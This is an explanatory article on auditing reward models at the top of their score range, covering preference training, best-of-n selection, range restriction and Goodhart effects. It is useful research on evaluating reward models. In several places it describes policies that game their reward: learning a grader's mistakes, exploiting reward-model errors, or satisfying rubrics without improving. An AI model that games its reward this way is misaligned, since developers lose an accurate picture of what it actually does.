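# Auditing reward models on their highest-scoring answers

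## How reward models are used, and the argument for checking their highest scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on rewards based on people's judgments of its answers. Developers turned to it for tasks where nobody can write a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

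Reward models are used because people are too slow to score every answer a language model gives during training. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, raters compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, and these comparisons were used to train the reward model. The language model then trained on a set of 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers. The result of this last stage depends on how well the score predicts what a rater would have chosen. A score can predict this well on average and still be wrong about the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones training pushes the language model toward. A tail audit checks for this failure by having raters, or a verifier stronger than the reward model, judge an oversample of those answers.

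### From comparisons to scores

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn, workers saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a parallel task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the team used this only to drop the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so each comparison in the dataset records only which answer won.

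The margin has to come from a statistical model, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so raters should choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

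Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs one number at the end of the answer. They then train the model to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the raters' choices. The loss for a single comparison is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

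Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the loss uses only the difference between the two scores, so nothing in the data ties the scale on one prompt to the scale on another. A score of 5 for a poem and a 5 for a tax question need not mean the same thing. Anyone who refers to the highest-scoring answers therefore has to specify whether they mean the best for each prompt or the best overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, the top five answers overall include two for one prompt and none for another.

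### Training a policy on the scores

The language model in training is called the policy. Its standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy π, and π₀ is the model as it stood before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the policy starts out with many useful abilities and because the reward model is an imperfect proxy, which a policy free to wander could exploit.

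This objective has an exact solution, in which the policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β at 0.5, scoring one point above another answer multiplies an answer's relative probability by e², about 7.4. A smaller β favours high scores more strongly. In practice the penalty is often weak. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.001, and since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty subtracted less than a tenth of a point from the reward. They thought it might be unnecessary. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have since removed it, as training runs grew longer and their rewards became harder to over-optimise.

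No one can compute the ideal policy for a real language model, so developers approximate it by sampling. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes how its developers did this for reasoning problems. The policy writes 32 answers to a prompt, a grader gives each a 1 or a 0, and training pushes the policy towards or away from each answer according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If only one answer passes, the push towards it is 31 times as large as the push away from each failure, and the policy learns the grader's mistake if that answer should have failed.

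Best-of-n does the same job without training. The developer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to fine-tune on later. It is also the cleanest case for analysis. Rank the starting model's possible answers by score, and let u, between 0 and 1, be an answer's position in the ranking. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence between the two works out as log n + (n−1)·E[log u], and because E[log u] equals −1/n for the winning answer, the result is

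KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Bai and colleagues most often used n = 16 when they collected data by best-of-n sampling. For n = 16, the KL divergence from the starting model is about 1.84 nats. The highest-scoring of the 16 answers has an 81 per cent chance of coming from the top tenth of what the starting model would write, as ranked by the reward model.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula is close to the true divergence when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as is normal with long answers.

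### Rubrics and verifiers

Rewards can also come from verifiers and rubric graders instead of a model of people's preferences. A verifier automatically passes or fails an answer by comparing its final result with a known solution, or by running a program against a set of tests. A rubric grader falls between a preference model and a verifier. A person or, more often, another language model writes a weighted list of criteria for each prompt, and a grading model decides yes or no on each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight.

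*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which naming the correct diagnosis and recognising an emergency have high weights, and mentioning the usual treatment has a low one. If the weights were 5, 5 and 1, an answer that gets the diagnosis and the treatment but misses the emergency would score 6/11, or about 0.55.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two older kinds of reward. Preference models apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. Rubrics can be used for open-ended tasks and make the criteria explicit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they are still proxies, and a policy can learn to satisfy the rubric without getting better.

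Pipelines in 2026 mix all three. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using rule-based verifiers for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, its developers replaced the conventional scalar reward model with the policy itself, which they trained to grade answers as well as produce them, using only a small set of human annotations. It grades by reasoning in text, guided by rubrics. For general tasks, *GLM-5* combines rules, learned scoring models and text-generating graders. Its developers consider the scoring models easier to exploit and the text-generating graders noisier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) stays closest to classic RLHF. It uses verifiers for logic, code and science, and a rubric judge for research reports. For tasks without a checkable outcome, a reward model trained on preference pairs compares each answer with a fixed reference. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their full recipes.

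Which answers count as highest-scoring depends on the type of reward. A learned preference model gives almost every answer a different score, so its top 1 per cent is a definite set. A rubric has a maximum score, and Zhang and colleagues warn that excellent answers and merely great ones can easily tie. With a verifier, the highest-scoring answers are all those that passed, which may be most of them late in training.

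### What a tail audit is, and why one might want it

The upper tail is the highest-scoring fraction of answers for a given reward model, policy and set of prompts. An audit has to specify all three because the tail depends on each of them. For example, a score that was exceptional for the starting policy may be ordinary for the trained one.

A tail audit checks the policy's highest-scoring answers, whereas benchmarks for reward models typically use a fixed collection of answer pairs. They report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the same answer as the rater. The pairs predate the policy, so few of them may resemble what it now writes. A random spot check can use the policy's current answers, but nearly all the answers it samples are typical ones. Bai and colleagues, for instance, compared the judgments of researchers, crowdworkers and reward models on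 about 320 examples from their test set. A random draw of 320 answers contains about three from the top 1 per cent, and has a 4 per cent chance of containing none. If one in ten of those top answers were badly overrated, the draw would most likely include none of the overrated ones.

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) describes a closely related audit in robotics, where a reward model predicts how useful a robot's candidate action will be. The paper labels a case a "high-score mismatch" when the predicted utility is at least 0.58, the utility measured by carrying out the action is at most 0.42, and the gap is at least 0.20. The researchers hold the reward model fixed and train a separate auditor to detect these mismatches. They can check which model is right by carrying out the action, but there is seldom an equivalent test for an essay or a piece of advice.

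The argument for tail audits in RLHF rests on five premises.

1. **Optimisation draws the answers that shape training from the top of the score range.** Best-of-n does this by construction, and the factor exp(r/β) does it more gradually. Zhang and colleagues worked out an idealised case in which scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward model merely puts answers in the wrong order. With β at 0.1, an answer at the very top counts about 150 times as much towards the final result as one in the middle. Real runs are less uniform. In one of Anthropic's, the policy's harmlessness scores climbed into the upper tail of the comparison data while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range. Many policies from that stage of the project recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all.

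2. **Reward models err more there than on typical answers.** This is a claim about how often errors occur, whereas the previous one is about how much each error costs. If top answers dominate training, an even error rate would already be a reason to look there first, and a higher one makes the case stronger. Errors need not be ruinous, though. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that the training of language models is robust to erroneous rewards, so the kind of error may matter more than the count.

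3. **Raters can see those errors.** Anthropic's team told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, and they still often preferred answers with links that led nowhere. A reward model that learned a mistake from raters will probably pass an audit by the same raters.

4. **A fixed number of labels finds more of what matters there than elsewhere.** Every label on a top answer is one that a developer could have spent on a random answer, or on a pair the reward model finds hard to separate. The audit has to beat those uses, and finding some errors is not enough for that.

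5. **The findings can be acted on in time.** Bai and colleagues refreshed their reward models and policies roughly weekly, which leaves room for a correction between rounds. In a single long run the policy keeps adapting to the reward while raters work, and by the time the labels come back it may have moved on to a different hack, meaning another way of earning a high reward without doing what the task intended.

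## What it means to agree at the top of the score range

The second premise of the case for tail audits is that reward models err more on their highest-scoring answers than on typical ones. Whether an audit supports this premise depends on which errors the auditors count and which answers they treat as the highest-scoring. For example, a reward model can put its top answers in the wrong order but correctly score them all as good. It can also rank nearly every pair correctly while giving its highest score to a bad answer.

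### Four kinds of agreement

The usual measure of agreement is pairwise accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as their true quality. A reward model's accuracy can therefore vary with the prompt and with how the pairs are drawn. Accuracy also does not measure the size of the gap between two scores. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

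A reward model is calibrated if the gap between two answers' scores correctly predicts how often raters prefer the higher-scoring one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters should choose an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues tested calibration by grouping pairs by score difference and comparing the reward model's accuracy at each difference with the formula's prediction. A model can rank answers accurately and still be poorly calibrated. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the rankings, but it raises the predicted 73% to more than 99.99%. Best-of-n would pick the same answers on either scale, but a policy trained on the larger scores with a KL penalty would behave as if β were ten times smaller.

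*WildReward* (2026), which describes reward models trained on people's ordinary conversations with chatbots, reports an average calibration error below 3% on a benchmark. The paper first fits a slope and an offset to turn score differences into probabilities, which removes any overall stretching of the scale. This average also gives little information about the highest-scoring answers, because only about one in 10,000 random pairs has both answers in the top 1%.

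A third kind of agreement is correct ranking within the top group. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the order of the best 10% of answers. Only 1% of random pairs fall wholly inside that group, so the model's pairwise accuracy is 99%. Yet a policy optimised hard enough against it will end up producing answers at the 90th percentile of quality instead of the best ones. A second reward model ranks the best 10% correctly, places them above the rest, and reverses the order of everything else. Its accuracy is 19%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the idealised calculations of Zhang and colleagues, a model like this second one guides training almost as well as a perfect one once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its starting point.

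The last kind of agreement is correct level, which is whether a top score means a good answer. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Whether or Where?* with a curve that gives the average true quality of answers at each score percentile. The quality of best-of-n is a weighted average of this curve. The weight moves towards higher percentiles as n grows, and at n = 64 about half of it is above the 99th percentile. A larger n can therefore make the chosen answers worse only if the curve turns down somewhere. The reversed top 10% in the previous example is a mild case because the highest-scoring answers are still good, whereas in a severe case they are worse than average.

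Gui and colleagues looked for severe cases among 13 learned reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, using data from a 2024 benchmark. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than the average answer to the same prompts. In principle, a reward model can fail this way even if its overall ranking accuracy is fairly high. In one of their simulations, quality fell as n grew even though ranking accuracy was 83%. On the real data, however, overall ranking accuracy mostly tracked direct measurements of the top of the score range, and it predicted where a limit on n would help almost as well as they did. A team that knows its reward model ranks poorly therefore already has reason to doubt its highest-scoring answers.

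Preference training determines only the differences between scores, so a high score alone doesn't show that an answer is good. To find out, auditors have to grade the top-scoring answers on an outside scale or compare them with answers of known quality.

### Which answers are the highest-scoring

The most literal reading of "the top of the score range" is the top percentile of scores over all prompts. Since preference training does not tie the scale on one prompt to the scale on another, this group mixes good answers with answers to prompts where any answer scores high. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this problem, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change how that prompt's answers rank. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in scores for the six reward models they studied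 most closely. For human ratings on the same prompts, the share was about zero.

Suppose differences between prompts account for half the variance in scores, and scores follow a normal distribution. If a prompt's average score is two standard deviations above the typical prompt's, about a tenth of its answers will be in the overall top 1%. If a prompt's average is one standard deviation below, the best of 16 answers to it will typically land near the 70th percentile overall. An audit of the pooled top 1% would almost never include that answer, although best-of-16 sampling would show it to a user.

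Some of the difference in scores between prompts reflects real differences in answer quality, and subtracting each prompt's average score removes that too. On an older dataset, where 26% of the variance in human ratings also lay between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of answers by score. When they first subtracted the prompt averages, the answers they kept were worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Subtracting a constant also doesn't remove every difference between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) plotted score against rank for 100 answers to each of ten prompts, and the relation differed from prompt to prompt.

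"Highest-scoring" can also mean the best of n answers to one prompt. Any constant added to all of a prompt's scores then cancels out, which is useful for studying selection but hides prompts on which every answer scores too high. If all the answers to a prompt are poor, a reward model can correctly pick the least poor one and still score it too high. The choice of n also matters, because a defect confined to the top 0.1% of answers will rarely show until n approaches 1,000.

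Measures designed for this setting are stricter than pairwise accuracy. *RMGAP* (2026) gives each reward model one preferred answer and three rejected ones, and counts a success only if the preferred answer outscores all three. A model with 90% accuracy on each comparison and independent errors would succeed 73% of the time. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had the language model GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The grades correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 within prompts, and picking the top-graded answer captured 21% of the gain from perfect selection. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which both GPT-5 and the reference labels rated all the answers high or all of them low.

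After training, the policy's ordinary answers may score as high as the starting model's best 1%, so an auditor could count all of them as the top of the score range. These answers are the closest to what users will see, but comparing them with each other can miss a hack that has spread to nearly all of them. If two answers share the hack, raters will choose between them on other grounds, and the reward model may well agree with their choice. The hack shows up only when raters compare these answers with an earlier policy's or grade answers one at a time. Auditing only the top 1% of the new policy's answers has a related weakness, because it treats the other 99% as typical even though the starting model would seldom have written any of them.

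With a pass/fail verifier, all accepted answers tie at the top, so ranking within the group and calibration have no meaning. Only level, the share of accepted answers that are right, can still be measured. It depends on the policy and the prompts as much as on the verifier. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, about 0.2% of accepted answers are wrong on prompts the policy solves 90% of the time, but two-thirds are wrong on prompts it solves 1% of the time. An average over all accepted answers hides the high error rate on hard prompts, because easy prompts supply most of the passes. Looking only at accepted answers also misses any correct ones that a stricter verifier has rejected.

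### Why accuracy falls at the top even when nothing is wrong

Suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's score is true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.7. Both follow a normal distribution. The correlation ρ between score and quality is 1/√(1 + 0.7²), or 0.82. The chance that the reward model ranks a random pair correctly is

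1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which comes to about 81%. For pairs in which both answers are in the top 1% by score, it is only about 62%.

The reward model's error is the same size across the score range, but its accuracy falls in the top 1% because the scores there lie close together. The average gap between two scores is 1.38 for random pairs and 0.39 for pairs in the top 1%, so an error of the usual size reverses the order more often. For a score gap of Δ, the chance of a correct ranking is Φ(0.83Δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0.4 gives 63% anywhere on the scale, so the reward model remains calibrated at the top. High scores also still indicate good answers, since the average answer in the top 1% is 2.2 standard deviations better than the mean and fewer than one in a thousand is below average. If both answers come from the middle third by score, the reward model ranks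 them correctly only 61% of the time, slightly worse than at the top.

Researchers who study entrance exams call this effect range restriction. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants whose test scores correlated at 0.57 with later success. When they admitted the top 20% on test scores and school grades combined, the correlation among those admitted was 0.37. A small part of the fall arose because good grades could make up for a poor test, but removing that effect raised the correlation only to 0.40. They cite the psychologist Cyril Burt, who had much earlier called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it orders the people it admitted.

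Researchers in automatic summarisation have had the same argument. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, found that automatic metrics which behave alike on average summaries disagree strongly on high-scoring ones. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, split the score range into thirds and compared metrics within each. On one dataset the rank correlation between two common metrics was 0.57 over the whole range, 0.29 in the top third, 0.21 in the middle third and 0.09 in the bottom third, so the two metrics agreed less within every third than over the whole range, and least in the bottom third. On the other dataset, some pairs of metrics agreed least at the top. The study compares metrics with each other and involves no human raters, but its advice to use score bands of equal width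 applies to reward models too.

A raw drop in accuracy among high-scoring pairs is therefore no evidence that calibration has worsened. Bai and colleagues found such a drop in their own reward models and listed three explanations: the scores were close together, sophisticated answers may be harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few sophisticated answers.

### Controls that could show a real decline

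Exam researchers often correct for range restriction with a formula. The standard formula, as Zimmermann and colleagues explain, assumes that the prediction error is equally large at every score level. A tail audit is meant to test that assumption, so auditors cannot rely on it. Researchers also disagree about the size of the correction. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* describes one camp that would raise correlations by at most 30% and another that would raise them by 30% to more than 70%. It is safer to control for range restriction when choosing the pairs.

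The most direct control is to compare accuracy on pairs from the top and middle of the score range that have the same score gap. In the worked example, accuracy on pairs with a gap of 0.4 would be 63% in both places. If it were 55% for the top pairs, the reward model would really be less reliable there. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) includes a similar analysis, limited to pairs of summarisation systems whose automatic scores differed by small, realistic amounts. On those pairs, the correlation between human judgments and ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, was close to zero.

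Raters are noisy too, and *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that noise in human labels keeps even a perfect metric from a perfect result. To find the ceiling, auditors need a second rater on the same pairs. If each rater picks the truly better answer with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, two raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 65% means that a is about 0.77, so a perfect reward model would match a single rater only 77% of the time. The reward model's own accuracy can then be estimated as

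(measured accuracy − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

The second rater has to judge the pairs under study, because agreement measured on random pairs will be too high. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes simulations in which range restriction also lowered agreement between raters, by an amount that depended on how the selection worked.

The comparison can mislead even on the same pairs. Suppose each rater in the worked example also perceives quality with an independent error of 0.7, and so is just as reliable as the reward model.

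| Pairs | Reward model and true order | Reward model and a rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 73% | 73% |
| Both in the top 1% by score | 62% | 58% | 65% |
| Both in the middle third by score | 61% | 57% | 64% |

On random pairs, the reward model agrees with a rater as often as a second rater does. In the top 1%, it agrees seven points less often than the second rater does, although it is no less reliable there. This shortfall arises because selecting pairs by the model's own scores narrows the differences in score much more than the differences in quality that raters see. Correcting for rater noise does not remove this effect. It raises the 58% in the table to 65%, which is close to the true 62% and far from the 81% for random pairs. The bottom row of the table shows the same seven-point shortfall in the middle of the range. A larger shortfall at the top than among mid-range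 pairs with similar score gaps would be a sign of real decline.

Auditors can also restore the range by comparing top answers with mid-range answers to the same prompt. In the example, an answer from the top 1% is truly better than a random answer about 97% of the time, and a single noisy rater would prefer it about 92% of the time. If raters preferred it only 70% of the time, range restriction could not be the cause, and it would be doubtful that the top answers deserve such high scores. This comparison doesn't test the order within the top group, so auditors still need the matched pairs.

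### Two hard cases

When raters are indifferent between two excellent answers, their votes split evenly, and any reward model will agree with a randomly chosen rater half the time. Counting the other half as errors would penalise the model for failing to find an order that does not exist. The level of the scores is right, since both answers are good, so only calibration can fail. If the scores differ by two points, the reward model predicts that 88% of raters will choose the same answer. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy would then raise the odds of that answer over the other by a factor of about 55, and users would lose some variety but no quality.

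An audit can't detect that raters are evenly split on a pair of answers if it collects only one vote and that vote must name a winner. It needs several raters per pair, or at least the option of a tie. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains graders to predict what share of raters would prefer each answer instead of naming a winner, and one version of its training reward penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily. Such a grader should give each of two equally good answers a probability near one half of being preferred. An even split can also mean that raters disagree strongly, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

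A tie in the scores is weaker evidence of indifference than a tie among raters. In Landesberg's study, the GPT-5 grader used only about 20 different grades, and in 99% of cases it gave the top grade to more than one answer. Many of these ties came from the coarse scale. When the grader was asked to directly compare two answers that it had tied but the reference labels had not, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time. Its scores agreed with the reference labels 68% of the time on pairs it had not tied, and 55% of the time when each tie counted as half a success.

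In the opposite case, one bad answer gets a top score. Bai and colleagues give an example, written by hand by researchers, in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing, while the other fluently explains the Electoral College but puts the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250. The reward models scored the second answer much higher.

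Suppose a policy writes an answer like this once in every 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it above everything else. Only 0.2% of random pairs would include such an answer, so pairwise accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 points, and average calibration error would hardly change. But best-of-64 would return a bad answer for about 6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 for 63%. Bad answers would make up 10% of the top-scoring 1% of answers and appear in 19% of the pairs drawn from that group. Raters could spot them by comparing them with other top answers or by grading them alone. However, raters who don't know that there are 538 electors could pass the answer on all four measures.

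## Why errors should gather among the highest scores

Choosing answers by score bunches their scores together and also selects for positive errors, because an overrated answer is more likely to reach the top than an equally good one that the reward model underrates. The damage depends on where the errors come from. With ordinary noise, the chosen answers are still good, though less good than their scores suggest. Rare huge errors, unfamiliar answers and a policy that learns to trigger the reward model's mistakes can make further optimisation useless or harmful.

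### Selection on noise

Decision analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the recommended option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The recommended option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals the best option's value. That value is at least as high as the recommended option's value. So the recommended option's estimate is on average at least as high as its value.

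In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error, and with ten such options it averages 1.54. The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

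The earlier worked example, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.7 for error, shows the size of the effect for a reward model. Scores then have a standard deviation of 1.22. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 answers scores about 3.06. Quality accounts for 67% of the variance in scores, and for the same share of any high score. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore 2.05, and the other 1.01 points are error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula for this overestimate,

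√(V(1 − λ)) · m_n

where V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, and m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

The overestimate grows with n, from 0.62 for the best of 10 to 1.30 for the best of 1,000. But it stays at a third of the score, and quality also rises, from 1.26 to 2.66. Noise that is independent of quality can never make selection worse than a random pick, because a better answer is always at least as likely to exceed any given score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of overestimate regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. The paper describes it as the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction.

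Smith and Winkler recommend the same correction, which in the example means multiplying every score by 0.67. This makes the scores accurate on average but doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would choose the same answers. Preference training already does some of this shrinking, because the loss penalises score gaps that predict stronger preferences than raters have. If an audit found that the top answers were somewhat overrated but still the best available, there would be little to repair.

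Selection on noise does more harm when a developer accepts any change that seems to improve the model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers changes that each make a model worse by an amount e, measured with noise of standard deviation e. About 16% of these changes will look like improvements and be accepted, with an average apparent gain of 0.53e, even though each one makes the model worse.

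Real reward models often gain much less from selection than the worked example suggests. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested 14 reward models, including a baseline that uses only length, on five benchmarks with checkable answers. In 30 of the 70 model-benchmark combinations, taking the highest-scoring of 32 answers did worse than always taking the same sample number, such as the 17th, with the best number chosen in hindsight. Sample numbers carry no information, so the best one beats a random pick only by luck, typically by no more than about five points with about 500 questions. The reward models in those 30 cases therefore beat random choice by a few points at most. Independent noise of the size in the worked example would have left a much larger gain.

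### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors almost never occur under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when they do occur. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. They prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence from the starting policy, however small, some policy achieves that reward within that divergence. If the extreme rewards come from error and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the starting policy, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

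A numerical example shows how the KL penalty fails. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³ for large t. The starting model then scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that does so once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises the average reward by about 1.5 points at a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. A policy that scores above 10,000 once in 10,000 answers achieves the same gain at a divergence of only 0.0017 nats. If scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, a gain of 1.5 points would require at least 1.1 nats.

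The outcome reverses when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β falls to zero. They find a similar contrast, under slightly stronger assumptions, when a developer accepts only answers above a score threshold. If errors are light-tailed, a very high score then comes from a good answer with some error in its favor. If errors are heavy-tailed, it comes from an extreme error on an ordinary answer, and raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back down to where it began.

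El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome of optimising a measure to the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 short texts by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and so were a smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, although light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Rubric graders and pass/fail verifiers have a maximum score,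 which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. For unbounded rewards, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which is harsher on large increases in an answer's probability.

Light-tailed errors do not make a reward model safe, though, because the errors may depend on the answer's quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that quality rose and then fell as optimisation continued, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. Nearly all the highest scores then go to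 middling answers with large errors. The paper says the quality of these answers approaches 0 as the score rises. The limit should be 1, because the best middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but in either case quality stops improving while the score continues to rise.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the result of best-of-n as depending on whether the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Even when scores are normally distributed, wrong answers can take the top scores if their scores vary enough. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right. The right ones score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. If we draw one of each, the reward model scores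 the right answer higher 71% of the time. Among answers that score above 1, 66% are right. This share falls to 50% above 3 and 26% above 4, a score that only about one answer in 400 exceeds. Wrong answers outnumber right ones there because the reward model scores them less consistently, even though no single error is extreme.

### Few training examples at the top

Reward models may well be inconsistent about kinds of answers that were rare in their training data. *Embedded Agency* uses the term extremal Goodhart for cases where optimisation leaves the range in which a measure and its goal were correlated, and compares the problem to extrapolating from data. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

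The reward model is trained on few high-scoring answers because the starting model rarely writes them. Suppose raters compare 50,000 random pairs of the starting model's answers. About 1,000 pairs will include an answer from the top 1%, so the reward model can learn that such answers beat ordinary ones. But only about five pairs will have both answers in the top 1%, so the reward model gets almost no data on how to rank those answers against each other.

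A trained policy can also produce answers far from anything in the data. If a policy writes only answers from a set to which the starting model gives probability p, and keeps their relative frequencies, its KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/p). At 10 nats, the set has a probability of one in 22,000, and at 20 nats, one in 485 million. Best-of-16 stays close to the starting model, at no more than 1.84 nats. A large divergence means that raters would almost never have seen anything similar in random samples from the starting model. It doesn't prove that the answers are bad or even high-scoring, since a change of style can also cause it.

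Razin and colleagues measured how a reward model's accuracy depends on the source of its training comparisons, using a second reward model as a stand-in for human raters. A reward model trained only on answers by other language models was 76.2% accurate on such answers and 58.7% accurate on those of the policy it was meant to train. One trained on the policy's own answers was 63.0% accurate on the other models' answers and 66.0% accurate on the policy's. The study compared sources of answers, not typical answers with top-scoring ones, but accuracy should depend on training data in the same way as a policy moves toward the highest scores.

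Developers can use good answers from stronger models, but these differ from the policy's own answers in more than quality. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 of them to 5,000 of the policy's answers did not help a preference model guide the policy, though they note that others have succeeded with far larger datasets. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons from best-of-n samples, as Bai and colleagues did with n = 16, which gives them higher-scoring training answers that still come from the policy.

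Scarce training data makes a reward model's errors on unusual answers larger in both directions, so it underrates some as badly as it overrates others. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then favors the overrated ones, because underrated answers are less likely to reach the top.

### Policies that search for flaws

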